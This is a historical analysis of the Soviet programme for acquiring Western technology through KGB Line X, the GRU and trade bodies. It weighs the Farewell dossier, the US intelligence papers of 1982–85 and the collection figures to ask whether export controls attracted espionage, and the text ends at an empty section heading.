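# KGB Line X, Western export controls and the theft of withheld technology

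## How the Soviet Union organised the collection of Western technology

From 1970 the Soviet Union ran a centrally planned programme to obtain technology from the United States, Western Europe and Japan, mainly for its armed forces and the industries that supplied them. Soviet weapons designers listed the Western machines, blueprints and research reports they wanted, and a commission in Moscow approved and funded the requests. Intelligence officers, trade officials and scientists then tried to fill them. Many of these collectors belonged to Line X, the overseas arm of Directorate T, which handled science and technology for the KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service. The collectors bought some items legally, gathered many from open publications, and stole the rest or smuggled them past Western export controls.

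Gus Weiss, who worked on international economics at the US National Security Council, was one of the few American officials to suspect a plan of this kind in the 1970s. *Duping the Soviets* (Weiss, 1996) dates the first documentary proof to 1981, when the KGB colonel Vladimir Vetrov was passing files to French intelligence. Much of the public description of the programme comes from papers that American intelligence agencies wrote over the next few years. The Reagan administration was arguing for tighter export controls at the time, which may have influenced the papers.

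The programme is an unusually well-documented case of a state trying to get technology its rivals would not sell. It bears on a question AI developers now face when they keep a model from general release, which is whether withholding a technology attracts thieves who would not otherwise have tried to steal it.

### What Moscow was short of

Weiss granted that the Soviet Union had earned its good reputation in pure research and rocketry. But managers struggled to turn laboratory results into products, quality control was poor, and even the defence sector could not keep proper track of its costs. In computers and microelectronics, the country trailed Western standards by more than a decade.

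Much the same diagnosis appears in the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985), which Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger released that September. It names no author, but the CIA very probably wrote it. Gates (1985), in *Letter to (Sanitized) from Robert M. Gates*, sent out copies as the agency's deputy director for intelligence and remarked that the recipient might find the graphics and style familiar. According to the paper, Soviet engineers were weak at designing, testing and integrating advanced systems, and especially at getting sophisticated devices into mass production. *Soviet Acquisition* attributes these weaknesses to poor incentives, rigid bureaucracy, too much secrecy and isolation from the West. It adds that reform was unlikely to end the dependence on Western technology as long as Moscow wanted military parity.

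The Soviet approval system also created some of the demand for Western papers. Officials had to compare every major project, civilian or military, with the best Western technology before they approved it, and the rules required further comparisons as the design progressed. A designer with no data on the foreign product was presumably in a weak position. A Western document showing that an idea worked could also help him overcome his superiors' doubts. This demand had little to do with what the West chose to control.

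The Air & Space Forces Association's *Moscow's Technology Parasites* (1984) is mostly alarmed in tone, but it cites US intelligence experts who thought the Soviet Union could have developed a large modern arsenal without foreign designs. In most cases, they said, the borrowed technology sped up projects already under way or lowered their risk of failure.

### CoCom, détente and the reorganisation of 1970

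The Soviet Union had long copied foreign technology. After the Second World War, its engineers reproduced an entire American bomber as the Tu-4 and powered the MiG-15 fighter with a copy of a Rolls-Royce jet engine. As Weiss recounts, the Soviet government and the Central Committee of the Communist Party reorganised this work in 1970 to deal with the technological lag. They set up Directorate T inside the KGB's foreign intelligence arm, the First Chief Directorate, to tap the research programmes of Western economies.

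The new unit faced an established system of Western controls. Japan and most NATO members, fifteen countries in all, belonged to CoCom, the Coordinating Committee, where they agreed on a list of products and data to keep from communist states. Selling anything above the agreed limits required a special exception. CoCom was set up early in the Cold War. The CIA's secret report *Soviet Acquisitions of Western Technology and Its National Security Implications* (1982) gives the date as January 1950, but the public version, reprinted in the Congressional Research Service's *Technology Transfer and National Security Issues* (1982), gives 1949. Neutral countries such as Sweden and Austria stayed outside the committee, and smugglers exploited this.

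The collectors' work then became easier under détente, the attempt by President Richard Nixon and his chief foreign policy adviser, Henry Kissinger, to ease relations with Moscow through arms control, trade and investment. In Weiss's reading, Soviet leaders saw détente as a way to get grain, foreign credits and technology. The two governments created joint commissions on subjects such as agriculture, nuclear energy and computers, and from 1972 Soviet specialists toured American firms and laboratories. Line X put its people among them. American officials knew or suspected that about a third of one 100-member agricultural delegation were intelligence officers.

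Weiss describes another episode that shows how much Soviet visitors could see without breaking any law. Leading scientists and managers from the Soviet computer and electronics industry obtained visas to visit a small maker of liquid-crystal watches on Long Island. Three days before the visit, they asked to add nearly every American computer and semiconductor firm to the tour. The Defense Department had no time to object, a gap in the American regulations that Line X had found by studying them.

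### The collectors

Directorate T had about 1,000 officers, nearly 300 of whom served abroad, according to the Office of the Secretary of Defense. Those serving abroad made up Line X. Most were scientists or engineers by training and profession. They typically posed as science attachés, trade officials or staff of international organisations, and some worked as "acceptance engineers", inspectors a customer sends to a supplier's factory to check the goods. The largest groups were probably in Bonn, Cologne, London, New York, Tokyo and Vienna. The Paris group had been one of the largest until the expulsions of 1983.

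The GRU, Soviet military intelligence, also collected Western technology and may have been more productive than Line X. All of its roughly 1,500 officers abroad had technical collection among their duties, rather than leaving it to a separate corps of science officers, and most had a technical education and years in a military specialism. They could also take cover jobs with Aeroflot, the state airline, or Morflot, the merchant fleet, which gave them more ways to get goods home. The GRU probably filled at least twice as many requests as the KGB did for several defence ministries. The Pentagon paper attributes this to the GRU's bolder style and clearer understanding of what the ministries wanted.

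Other bodies worked mostly in the open. The State Committee for Science and Technology, or GKNT, negotiated scientific agreements with Western governments, which gave Soviet visitors access to universities and laboratories. It also oversaw the scarce foreign currency for legal purchases and helped process what all the other collectors brought home. Senior KGB officers supervised its collecting abroad. The Academy of Sciences sent researchers on exchanges, and intelligence officers briefed them before they left. The Air & Space Forces Association, citing CIA testimony, reported that these researchers were also supposed to assess their Western colleagues as possible agents. The Ministry of Foreign Trade provided cover for hundreds of KGB and GRU officers in its offices around the world. It was also a large collector itself, specialising in chip-making and communications equipment, and it tried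 to fill most of its assignments openly.

The intelligence services of Eastern Europe collected much of the technology for the Soviet Union, often in return for economic concessions or Soviet arms. In the United States they may have done better than the Soviets against the most sought-after defence technology, since Americans saw them as a lesser threat and restricted their travel less. CIA analysts thought Moscow also used these services so that no defence ministry would depend on a single channel. One case in the CIA study that the Congressional Research Service reprinted involved William Bell, a radar engineer at Hughes Aircraft who was short of money. His neighbour, a Polish intelligence officer, was vice-president of Polamco, an Illinois machinery company owned by the Polish state. The two families became friends, and over three years Bell sold him more than 20 highly classified reports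 on future American weapons for about $110,000.

### From a design bureau's request to a delivery

*Potential for the Transfer of US Space Technology to the Soviet Union* gives the most detailed description of how a request for technology moved through the Soviet system. It is a National Intelligence Estimate, a joint assessment by the US intelligence agencies. The Director of Central Intelligence issued it, and the agencies' board approved it on 21 November 1984. It stayed classified until 2021. It is mainly about space, but it also describes how the whole programme worked.

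The cycle began with the Soviets gathering scientific and industrial literature in bulk from around the world and supplementing it with covert material such as intercepted communications. Research institutes and design bureaus in each defence industry searched this material for Western advances relevant to their own work, then wrote requests for what they wanted collectors to buy or steal. A design team could therefore use openly published Western sources to decide what to request.

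A Technical Centre under the GKNT compiled the requests and gave them priorities. The Military-Industrial Commission (VPK, from its Russian initials) made the final decision. It coordinated all Soviet weapons development, and its members included the ministers of the main defence industries. Twelve ministries sent it requests. Once the VPK approved a request, it became a "requirement", with a priority, a budget, a period of validity, the ministry that wanted the item, and the most likely source. Sometimes the entry named the person in the West who had it. The money came from a national fund of about half a billion rubles a year, which American analysts put at $1.4 billion in 1980 purchasing power.

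The VPK then assigned each requirement to one or more collectors, who delivered what they found to the Technical Centre. The centre recorded and evaluated the material, passed it to the ministries, and checked that institutes and factories were using it. Every research institute and design bureau had to send the centre a monthly report on the results, which it used to compile an annual report for the VPK. The VPK issued its own annual count of items obtained, requirements met and rubles saved. Copies went to the head of the government, the Central Committee and the headquarters of the collecting agencies, so the KGB and the GRU could see how their customers had rated them. Ministries had some reason to inflate these figures, and according to the Pentagon paper, Soviet managers tended to exaggerate savings.

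In one requirement from the early 1980s, the Ministry of the Electronics Industry sought a semiconductor memory tester, a machine that checks whether memory chips work, from the American firm Fairchild's Xincom line. According to the copy of the paper that Gates sent out, the ministry wanted a sample and documents, the budget was 4.5 million rubles, and the Ministry of Foreign Trade and the KGB were to do the job together. The priority code was B-I, for items that would substantially cut the time and expense of producing new weapons. The parts that three ministries wanted for a cruise missile's computer memory had the code A-I, "most critical", but a budget of only 170,000 rubles. The budgets evidently depended more on the equipment's price than on how badly it was needed.

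The collectors got the tester. Soviet engineers copied its design ideas in their own machine, which saved several hundred man-years of development, according to the paper. They could also use the original to help copy Western chips.

### When the GKNT turned to the spies

The most important rule for judging whether Western controls attracted espionage was that if the GKNT could not get a technology by open or legal means, it tasked Soviet intelligence with getting it clandestinely. The secret and public versions of the CIA study give this rule in almost the same words. The 1984 estimate from the Director of Central Intelligence adds that the order went through the VPK. Technology that open sources, exchanges and legal purchases failed to supply became a target for illegal purchase or classic espionage. As an example of this shift, the estimate reports that Moscow made more use of the East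 European services after Western governments restricted technology sales over the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

When the West embargoed an item, the Soviet Union seems generally to have shifted the job of acquiring it from its buyers to its spies. But this rule is an American summary of Soviet practice, which was looser. The VPK assigned the job of acquiring the memory tester to the trade ministry and the KGB at the same time, without waiting for the ministry to fail. Moscow treated all collection for the VPK as an intelligence operation, regardless of who did it or how.

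A Western restriction could lead the KGB to target an item, but Soviet collectors also sought promising technology that nobody had yet controlled. The Congressional Research Service reprint describes them at trade shows and small, inventive firms, trying to find new technology before Western governments recognised its military uses and restricted it.

### Two programmes

The requirement cycle dealt mainly in single samples and documents, which the VPK wanted so that designers could learn from them. By 1985 American analysts had concluded that the Soviet Union also ran a second programme to obtain production equipment in volume for use in factories. The Office of the Secretary of Defense calls this the trade diversion programme. It sometimes sought complete production lines or entire plants. Nearly all of the equipment, which included computers, chip-making machinery, machine tools and robots,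 was dual-use, meaning that it had both civilian and military applications. Much of it came through front companies and false end users.

The Ministry of Foreign Trade and the intelligence services ran this second programme together. Its centre appears to have been the ministry's Main Engineering and Technical Administration, or GITU, which was formally part of the ministry but staffed mostly by KGB and GRU officers. Its staff grew from about 12 people in 1970 to about 70 in 1983. The illegal volume purchases were probably worth far more than what the VPK's collectors brought in.

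American knowledge of the trade diversion programme was less firm. The 1985 paper describes it as only "apparently" administered separately and "probably less structured" than the VPK's programme. Still, the two called for different Western defences, mainly counterintelligence and company security against the VPK's collectors, and export licensing and cooperation between governments against trade diversion.

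The two programmes sometimes sought the same products for the same ministries, and some officers worked for both. The Fairchild tester fitted both programmes, because the electronics ministry wanted to copy it and also to buy it in volume for use in production. That may be why the VPK set aside so much for it, 4.5 million rubles, or about $12.6 million at the paper's own conversion rate.

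## The Farewell documents and how far they can be trusted

Vladimir Vetrov trained as an engineer before he joined the KGB, which sent him to Paris in 1965 to collect technology. AASSDN's *Affaire Farewell* (2021), an account from an association of French intelligence veterans, describes him recruiting sources and meeting them in the forest of Fontainebleau in the evenings and at weekends. In the summer of 1970 he got drunk and drove into a lamp post. Afraid of the consequences, he called Jacques Prévost, a senior employee of the electronics firm Thomson-CSF, who helped him hide the accident from Soviet officials. Oleson's *Farewell Dossier* (2024) adds that Prévost also belonged to the DST, the French counterintelligence service. The DST's first approach to Vetrov failed.

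Vetrov's next foreign posting, in Canada, ended early, apparently because of misconduct that his superiors knew about. Back in Moscow he went to work for Directorate T, where he assessed what Line X sent home and prepared files for the senior officials who approved new operations. It was a position of trust, but no one who held it could expect to go abroad again. He wrote a report on how to improve the system, and his superiors ignored it.

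In 1980 Vetrov contacted Prévost again and offered to spy for France. The offer reached the DST through Thomson-CSF's representative in Moscow, according to The American Spectator's *The Extraordinary Case of Farewell*. AASSDN's *Farewell* (2021), which presents a book by people involved in the case, dates the first delivery of documents to March 1981. Vetrov chose the DST, although its job was to catch spies inside France, because he believed that the KGB had penetrated the French foreign intelligence service. A French military attaché and his wife later took over contact with him. Vetrov passed papers to the wife by swapping shopping baskets with her in a Moscow market. The Americans supplied the technology for a camera to copy documents, and at first only they could develop its film.

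Weiss thought Vetrov acted for ideological reasons. The fullest research on his life, by the Russian journalist Sergei Kostin and the French writer Eric Raynaud, is less flattering. The summary of their book on LoveReading, a bookselling site, mentions a troubled marriage, a stalled career and heavy drinking. Kostin wrote that people who had known Vetrov laughed at the idea of him as a secret fighter against communism. Oleson reports that he never asked for money, though Kostin and Raynaud found that he eventually accepted 25,500 rubles, about four years' salary. His motives matter less because most of what he gave the French was paperwork written by other people, rather than his own account.

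François Mitterrand became president of France in May 1981, after the deliveries had begun. He was a Socialist and brought Communist ministers into the government, which worried Washington. At the Ottawa economic summit in July, he met Ronald Reagan privately, told him about the source and offered to share the material. It went to the CIA through Vice President George Bush. The French veterans credit this gesture with ending the tension between the two governments.

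Vetrov stopped turning up for meetings in February 1982. He had stabbed his mistress, who survived, and killed a man who came upon them. A Soviet court sentenced him to 12 years in prison, and the DST learned of his arrest only that autumn, from the Americans. The KGB discovered his espionage later. The veterans' account dates the discovery to April 1983, after France had expelled 47 Soviet diplomats, while Oleson attributes it to an incautious letter that Vetrov wrote to his wife. Both may be right, since in Kostin and Raynaud's version his prison letters raised suspicions, and the KGB then obtained part of a list of Line X officers in his handwriting from its source inside an allied service.

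### What he handed over

Weiss read the dossier at the time and listed its main contents. The dossier included the names of the Soviet organisations that collected technology, and summary reports from Directorate T on what the programme was meant to get, had got and still lacked. Vetrov also identified more than 200 Line X officers in ten KGB offices abroad and supplied more than 100 leads to people they had recruited.

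*U.S. Says Soviet Copies Some Arms* (The New York Times, 1985) reports that the Soviet documents behind the Pentagon's paper of that year included annual reports of the VPK. KGB headquarters received copies, so an evaluator there could plausibly have seen them. Some professionals still wondered how one officer could know so much in a service that kept its departments apart. The French veterans answer that secret files stayed in Vetrov's office for several days before going back to their safes. About 70 percent of his information concerned the United States.

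He generally did not know who the Western agents were and could only help describe them. But many of the stolen technical reports in the dossier were marked with the date and place they were taken, which helped investigators work out who had leaked them. He also answered French questions on subjects outside his work, such as Poland and the attempt to kill the Pope. AASSDN notes that he disliked being steered towards subjects he did not know well. His answers on those subjects deserve less weight than the documents.

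### Why request lists are good evidence

Historians of espionage usually have to work from arrests and seizures, which are a poor guide to what a state wants because they record only the operations that someone detected. They also bias the answer to whether Western controls attracted theft, because customs officers seize goods that need an export licence and prosecutors bring cases over secrets. A Soviet engineer who reads a public NASA report commits no crime and leaves no court file. A count of arrests would therefore make collection appear to follow Western controls even if it did not.

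Requirements do not have this problem, because the VPK wrote them before anyone had succeeded or failed. It listed open and secret material together and approved money for it, including more than 200,000 rubles for selected research documents on American antimissile defence. Its records could also reveal a dependence on unprotected material. The New York Times reported that public NASA documents had been the main source of aerospace material for the Soviet military programme from the mid-1970s to the early 1980s.

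The lists still have gaps. Designers could ask only for things they had heard of, so any technology the West had hidden completely would not appear. Vetrov's papers also seem to have covered the VPK's requests much better than the bulk buying of factory equipment.

Vetrov's arrest in February 1982 is a further limit, because he could not have supplied anything on the years after it. The 1985 paper gives averages for the "early 1980s" and predicts that the VPK would satisfy more than 5,000 requirements in the five-year plan ending in 1985. Those numbers must be projections or come from another source. The paper states only that the United States and allied countries obtained the information directly.

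### Were the papers genuine?

Mitterrand came to doubt the documents. CF2R (2009), a French centre for research on intelligence, reports that he remained convinced the affair was an American manipulation to keep France tied to NATO. According to Weiss, Mitterrand suspected the CIA of planting Vetrov to see whether France would share the material. He was furious when the journalist Edwy Plenel described the operation in *Le Monde* in 1985, and the head of the DST, Yves Bonnet, lost his post that summer. Some officers in the French foreign intelligence service suspected a Soviet deception instead.

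Neither theory explains much. A Soviet deception would have meant sacrificing a large part of the KGB's own technical network, and the veterans reasonably ask what goal could have justified that. An American deception would have required a mass of internal Soviet files and leads to real spies. One agent Vetrov exposed was Pierre Bourdiol, a French engineer who had worked for the KGB since 1973. AASSDN's *Quelles conséquences géopolitiques de l'affaire Farewell* (2021) reports that Vladimir Kryuchkov, a later head of the KGB, acknowledged that Vetrov's treason had put the service in difficulty.

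Stephen Meyer, who ran the Soviet strategic studies programme at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told The New York Times that experts believed the documents obtained by France were authentic. He expected them, if anything, to understate what the Soviet Union got from the United States, because the heads of its defence industry were admitting that they could not do their job without the Americans. Pride could have had that effect, but the ministries also had reasons to inflate the results. The lists of requests are probably the most reliable part of the record, because ministries could request an item without judging how useful it had been.

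### The American papers of 1982 and 1985

Most of the dossier remains unpublished. When historians and former officials met in Paris in 2012 to discuss its consequences, they left out all operational matters, and the organisers could find no Russian historian able or willing to take part. The available figures still come largely from what the US government chose to release.

The CIA had the French material when it completed its secret report of 23 February 1982. A public version followed in April, and Congress received it at hearings in May. The public version describes an inside source, a former East European intelligence officer who had revealed in the late 1970s how his side collected technology for Moscow. The agency had good reason to keep quiet about Vetrov, whose fate it probably did not yet know. The Congressional Research Service distributed the paper with the Reagan administration's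 proposals, which included stronger export controls, a longer list of technologies that should not leave the country and less Soviet access to university research.

The paper of September 1985 gave far more detail, and its release looks like part of a campaign. Thousands of copies were intended for defence contractors, foreign governments and others. Gates sent his copies to sympathetic readers in Washington, including the director of foreign policy studies at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, and an aide to a Republican senator. The opening page says that Western countries are "subsidizing the Soviet military buildup".

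Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defence and a leading advocate of tighter controls, answered reporters' questions about the release. Arms talks with the Soviet Union were about to resume in Geneva, and Reagan was to meet Mikhail Gorbachev in November. Perle denied that officials had timed the release to influence the climate around either, but said they had discussed its possible effect on the summit before the White House approved it.

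His other remarks suggest a more obvious motive. Perle called the paper a strong argument for letting fewer Russians visit, and he complained about "people whose primary interest is the promotion of trade". The New York Times took this as a reference to the Commerce Department. *Pentagon sheds light on how West's technology ends up in Soviet weapons* (Grier, 1985) describes a feud between the Defense and Commerce departments that had lasted several years. Commerce officials thought that tougher controls would cost more in lost trade than they gained in security.

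The secret intelligence estimate of 1984 and the CIA's secret report of 1982 describe much the same programme as the published papers, so American officials evidently believed what they published. The secret and public papers probably drew on many of the same sources, however, and so cannot confirm one another. The published papers are more likely to mislead through what officials selected and how they presented it than through invention.

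The ruble amounts and the counts of requests are safer to use than the dollar figures. The 1985 paper converts the VPK's yearly collection fund at about $2.80 to the ruble, but it converts the 35 million rubles that American radar documents reportedly saved Soviet industry to $55 million, or about $1.57 to the ruble. The two rates may both be defensible, because the paper describes the first sum as purchasing power and the second as the cost of equivalent research. Even so, comparing spending with savings in dollars will give the wrong answer. A congressional source warned Grier at the time that such conversions were tricky and that the real dollar value might be much lower.

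### Where the accounts disagree

Weiss calls Vetrov a colonel, while Oleson calls him a lieutenant colonel. The French veterans describe him as a chief armaments engineer, a grade they consider equivalent to colonel, which may explain the confusion.

The dossier is usually said to contain 4,000 documents, but its size is uncertain. AASSDN's report on the Paris meeting gives nearly 3,000, and Oleson writes of some 4,000 pages, which would be a much smaller collection. The number of Line X officers Vetrov named also varies, from more than 200 in Weiss to 222 in the veterans' account and 250 in Oleson, who also repeats Weiss's number. These may be counts of slightly different lists. The American Spectator's figure of some 400 agents refers to the people whose material Vetrov sorted. In all of these accounts, he exposed a large part of Line X.

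Weiss dates Vetrov's execution to 1983 and Oleson to January 1983, but the more common date, 23 January 1985, is almost certainly right. If the KGB uncovered his treason only in April 1983, it could not have shot him for it that January. The French defence library's record for *L'affaire Farewell* (Nart and Debain, 2013), whose co-author Raymond Nart had run the case at the DST, also gives 1985 as the year of his death. Oleson makes other careless errors, such as naming the French prime minister in January 1983 as Picard instead of Pierre Mauroy.

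Weiss's errors matter more because many later accounts repeat his. He took part in the events and wrote about them 14 years later. The dossier had confirmed his early suspicions, and in January 1982 he proposed the scheme to feed Line X altered products, so he is judging his own idea when he calls that operation a great success. He is a valuable witness to what the dossier contained and how Washington reacted to it, but a weaker one on its effects and on events in Moscow.

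Weiss also differs from the Pentagon on a central figure, the share of collection requirements filled. He wrote that Line X had filled two-thirds to three-quarters of its requirements, whereas the Pentagon's 1985 paper reports that collectors wholly or partly filled about one-third of the VPK's requirements each year. Weiss may have meant only the requests assigned to Line X, or the share it filled over several years, but he does not explain. The Pentagon's figure at least has a stated period and covers all the collectors.

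## What the collection figures show about controlled technology

In the early 1980s the VPK gave its collectors more than 3,500 requirements a year, and the number was growing by about 15 percent annually. These figures come from the paper that the Office of the Secretary of Defense released in 1985, so they reflect the biases of both the Soviet officials who reported the results and the American officials who published them.

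Collectors brought back about 100,000 documents and 6,000 to 10,000 pieces of hardware each year. Soviet military research projects used only about a fifth of the documents and half of the hardware. About half of the requirements that collectors filled were for the electronics and communications equipment industries. The electronics industry received more than 6,000 pieces of Western equipment between 1976 and 1980. The chemical industry came next with almost 4,000.

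The paper opens by claiming that virtually every Soviet military research project, more than 5,000 a year by the early 1980s, benefited from Western material. The benefits varied widely. Western material redirected the technical approach of about 100 projects a year and prompted several hundred new ones. It shortened or removed a phase of work in more than 1,000. It raised the "technical level" of several thousand. That phrase could cover a trivial improvement or a large one.

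Soviet collection directives also named more American universities as sources, where much of the research was open. The number rose from about 20 to more than 60 in the late 1970s and early 1980s. The VPK mostly wanted applied technology and engineering from them rather than basic science.

### How often the collectors succeeded

The National Academies' *Evidence on the Technology Transfer Problem*, a chapter in an expert panel's 1987 report on American export controls, gives an estimate of the share of requirements filled that falls between the Pentagon's one-third and Weiss's two-thirds to three-quarters. According to the panel, collectors fully satisfied more than 3,500 requirements during the five-year plan of 1976–80, or 50 percent of the total.

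The yearly figure of a third and the five-year figure of a half can both be right, because unfilled requirements stayed on the list. The summary volume of the Director of Central Intelligence's *Potential for the Transfer of US Space Technology to the Soviet Union* (1984) describes requirements with set periods of validity, which the VPK probably revised every year. The 3,000 to 5,000 requirements it issued annually included old ones it had amended or reapproved. A request that took three years to fill would therefore count as two failures and one success in the yearly figures, but as one success in the five-year total.

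A rough calculation supports this. If the VPK had 3,500 requirements in force in 1981, and the number had grown by 15 percent a year since 1976, its five annual lists for 1976–80 would have held about 11,700 entries. One-third of those is 3,900, which is close to the 3,500 or so requirements that collectors filled completely. The yearly third should be somewhat higher because it also includes requirements they filled only in part. If 3,500 was half the total, the VPK issued about 7,000 separate requirements over the five years, and each stayed on the list for an average of 1.7 years.

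Weiss's figure may be compatible with the other two, but there is no way to show that it is. Collectors who filled a third of the outstanding requests every year would have filled 56 percent of any one batch after two years and 70 percent after three, which is within his range. But this assumes that the leftover requests were no harder to fill than the earlier ones, and they probably were harder. Weiss does not give a period or explain whether partial success counted. He refers to Line X alone, and the Pentagon paper gives no separate success rate for the KGB. For the programme as a whole, one-third a year is the better number.

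The Pentagon took the low yearly rate as a strong sign that Western security and export controls were having an effect. That may be true, but showing it would require evidence that collectors failed more often with controlled items than with open ones, and the paper gives only a combined rate. Some requests may have gone unfilled because they were vague or because the collectors had too many others to pursue.

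### Which collectors brought the best material

The KGB, the GRU and the East European services helped fill 60 to 70 percent of the requirements that collectors fully met. The GKNT, the Academy of Sciences and the State Committee for Foreign Economic Relations, which all worked mainly in the open, accounted for about 20 percent, and the Ministry of Foreign Trade for about 15 percent. The shares overlap because several collectors sometimes worked on the same requirement.

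Soviet evaluators rated only 5 to 10 percent of the filled requirements, or 175 to 350 over the five years, as most significant for military research. The intelligence services helped fill about 90 percent of these, and the GKNT's group about 5 percent. A requirement that the intelligence services filled was thus roughly four to six times as likely to receive the top rating as one filled without them. The GRU, rather than Line X, may deserve much of the credit. It probably filled ten times as many requirements as the KGB for the communications equipment ministry, one of the two largest customers.

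American analysts included in the 90 percent every top-rated acquisition that involved an intelligence service, even those made jointly with open collectors, so the figure does not measure theft. The services also gathered a great deal of public material themselves. The Director of Central Intelligence estimated that well over half of what they acquired in the aerospace field was unclassified.

The division of labour also favoured the intelligence services. Moscow regarded Western defence contractors as difficult targets, because both companies and governments protected their work, so it assigned them mainly to these services. The services would therefore have brought back more of the best material even if their officers had been no more skilled than the trade officials.

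### How much of the best material was controlled

According to the Pentagon's figures, about 90 percent of the documents that the Soviet Union acquired each year were unclassified. But at least 70 percent of the documents and hardware that Soviet evaluators rated most significant were probably under some form of Western government control, such as classification, an embargo or an export licence.

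Copies of the paper differ on the second figure. The copy in the Pentagon's technical archive, a poor scan, appears to give 76 percent, while the copy Gates sent out gives 70. The National Academies panel, which cited the same paper, also gave a figure of about 70 percent, so 70 is probably correct. The difference has little effect on the result.

Not all unclassified documents were freely available, so the two figures need a common basis. Of the roughly 90,000 unclassified documents, 10 to 20 percent (9,000 to 18,000) were either company secrets or under export or other government controls. Adding the 10,000 or so classified documents gives 19,000 to 28,000 restricted documents, or 19 to 28 percent of the total. The table compares these shares with the share of top-rated acquisitions under control.

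| Restricted share of everything acquired | How many times richer the top-rated group was, at 70 percent controlled | The same, at 76 percent controlled |
|---|---|---|
| 19 percent (documents only, low estimate) | 3.7 | 4.0 |
| 28 percent (documents only, high estimate) | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| 35 percent (high estimate, plus all hardware) | 2.0 | 2.2 |

Among documents alone, the share of restricted material was about two and a half to four times as high in the most valued acquisitions as in acquisitions in general.

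The weakest part of this comparison is that the top-rated group included hardware. Nobody published the share of all hardware that was under control. In the late 1970s, collectors obtained about 700 embargoed dual-use products a year for copying, perhaps a tenth of the hardware, but that number excludes purely military equipment. The last row therefore uses an extreme case in which 10,000 pieces of hardware arrived each year and all of them were restricted. Even then, the share of restricted material was twice as high in the top-rated group.

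Company secrets bias the comparison the other way. The 19 to 28 percent includes proprietary documents that no government controlled, whereas the 70 percent covers government controls only. If all the restricted but unclassified documents were purely commercial secrets, only the 10,000 classified ones would remain in the baseline, and the controlled share of the top-rated group would be seven times the baseline share. The true ratio for government controls probably lies between the table's figures and seven.

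The 70 percent figure is easy to misread. The National Academies panel described it as the Soviets' own estimate for all the items they acquired in the West. The Pentagon paper applies it only to the most significant items, and its use of "probably" suggests that American analysts, rather than Soviet officials, determined which of those items were controlled. If 70 percent of all the documents had been controlled, only about 30,000 a year would have been freely available, but the paper's other figures imply at least 72,000.

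The panel added that the controlled share was about the same in the 1981–85 plan as in the previous five years, when Western controls were looser. If so, tighter controls did not noticeably change the make-up of the best material. But the evidence for the later plan is thin because Vetrov's deliveries ended early in its second year.

A more serious limit is that Soviet evaluators rated the items after delivery, so their ratings measure how useful a document or machine proved to be, not how much anyone had wanted it or why. The share of controlled items among requests that the VPK had coded A-I, its top priority, would be a much better guide to what Moscow sought, but the paper's summary of results does not include it.

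The closest thing to a published measure of demand is a ranking of the 100 largest American defence contractors by how often Soviet requests named them as sources. General Electric came first, followed by Boeing and Lockheed, and nine of the top ten were in aerospace. The order differed from a ranking by value of Pentagon contracts. General Dynamics, the largest contractor, came eighth in Soviet interest. The chemical company Du Pont came tenth, though it was 80th by contract value, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology came 13th, though it was 71st by contract value. These organisations had both secret and public work, so the ranking shows whose technology the VPK wanted but not whether it preferred the secret work.

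Military value also largely determined which technology Western governments controlled, and Soviet evaluators rated acquisitions by the same standard. Controlled technology and highly rated acquisitions would therefore have overlapped even if the controls had attracted no Soviet interest.

Between a quarter and a third of the most valued material was under no government control. Some of it came from scientific conferences, and the VPK named at least 35 of these in advance as sources. Papers that GRU officers collected from the International Radar Conference helped Soviet engineers improve circuits for satellite radars, and evaluators placed some of the conference material among their most significant acquisitions. The Soviets estimated that information from seven such meetings saved about 100 man-years of work.

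The ratings also compare items one by one, which favours secret material. According to the Director of Central Intelligence's estimate on space technology, items that the Soviets acquired clandestinely had a more direct effect on military programmes, item for item, but open-source material contributed more to the space effort overall because there was so much more of it.

### Why the savings are uncertain

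The VPK also estimated that Western technology saved 1.4 billion rubles in research costs between 1976 and 1980, with the yearly savings doubling over that period. The Soviet Union set aside more than that for collection, at about half a billion rubles a year, or 2.5 billion over the same five years.

That comparison is probably unfair to the programme. The fund was reserved for possible purchases, and with only a third of requirements filled each year, collectors may have left much of it unspent. The savings figure counted only part of what they acquired. The two sums may also not be in equivalent rubles, since the fund paid for foreign goods and the savings were mostly in Soviet wages and other running costs.

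Some of the accounting understated the savings. The figures generally left out capital costs, such as buildings and equipment that a ministry no longer needed, and included a recurring benefit only once. Western methods of making fibreglass, which Soviet industry used for high-pressure air tanks in submarines, saved 20 million rubles a year, but the VPK recorded that sum only for the year in which it acquired the technology.

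Other features of the savings figures probably made them too large. Managers had reason to exaggerate, and so did the collectors' superiors. *Soviets Angry at French Leak*, a press account from 1985, describes an internal Soviet report that praised the country's spies for raising their productivity significantly over the previous year. The savings were also partly forecasts. In 1980 the VPK recorded savings of about 400 million rubles, mostly in long-term research for weapons that the armed forces would not receive until the late 1980s or early 1990s. Soviet officials were estimating how much longer and costlier those projects would have been without Western help, and no one could check these estimates against a real project.

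The Pentagon paper reports that two ministries, one for aviation and the other for armour and electro-optics, saved almost half a billion rubles, which it equates to more than 100,000 man-years of research. That is just under 5,000 rubles per man-year. The man-year figure appears to be the ruble figure divided by a typical cost of labour, so it is not separate evidence of the savings.

The Pentagon judged the Soviet estimates conservative overall, despite the incentive to inflate them. The National Academies panel accepted that they might be, but concluded that the United States had no persuasive analysis of what the acquisitions were worth to Soviet research. The Pentagon had commissioned a study to provide one, but the panel and the other experts it consulted found the study's method and conclusions unconvincing.

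The paper also reports that Western technology cut up to two years from research projects at an advanced stage and up to five years from those at an early stage. But it also says that the basic time the Soviet Union needed to field an advanced weapon stayed about the same. Soviet designers seem to have used much of the time they saved to build more capable weapons, and a count of rubles saved on research would not include that improvement.

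## Large computers after the American export ban of 1974

Large computers are a useful case for studying how Soviet collectors reacted when a government withheld a particular product, which totals for the whole programme cannot show. The main American order on these computers has an exact date, and the official behind it wrote that it left Line X to obtain what the order withheld.

In late 1973 President Nixon asked his Council on International Economic Policy which computers, and which technology for making them, the United States could prudently sell to communist countries. Weiss ran the study. His team found that the Soviet Union was short of both computers and the money to import many. The team assumed that Moscow would spend what it had on the most powerful machines, which were the riskiest to sell because they could handle nuclear weapons calculations and cryptography. It recommended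 allowing exports of somewhat more powerful computers than before, restricting exports of the technology for making computers, and banning exports of the largest machines. Nixon approved the policy on 14 March 1974.

Weiss believed that the ban meant the Soviet Union could no longer get large computers openly from the West. If Soviet engineers wanted comparable machines, he thought, they would have to design and build their own, and Line X would have to supplement their work with espionage.

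### What the order allowed

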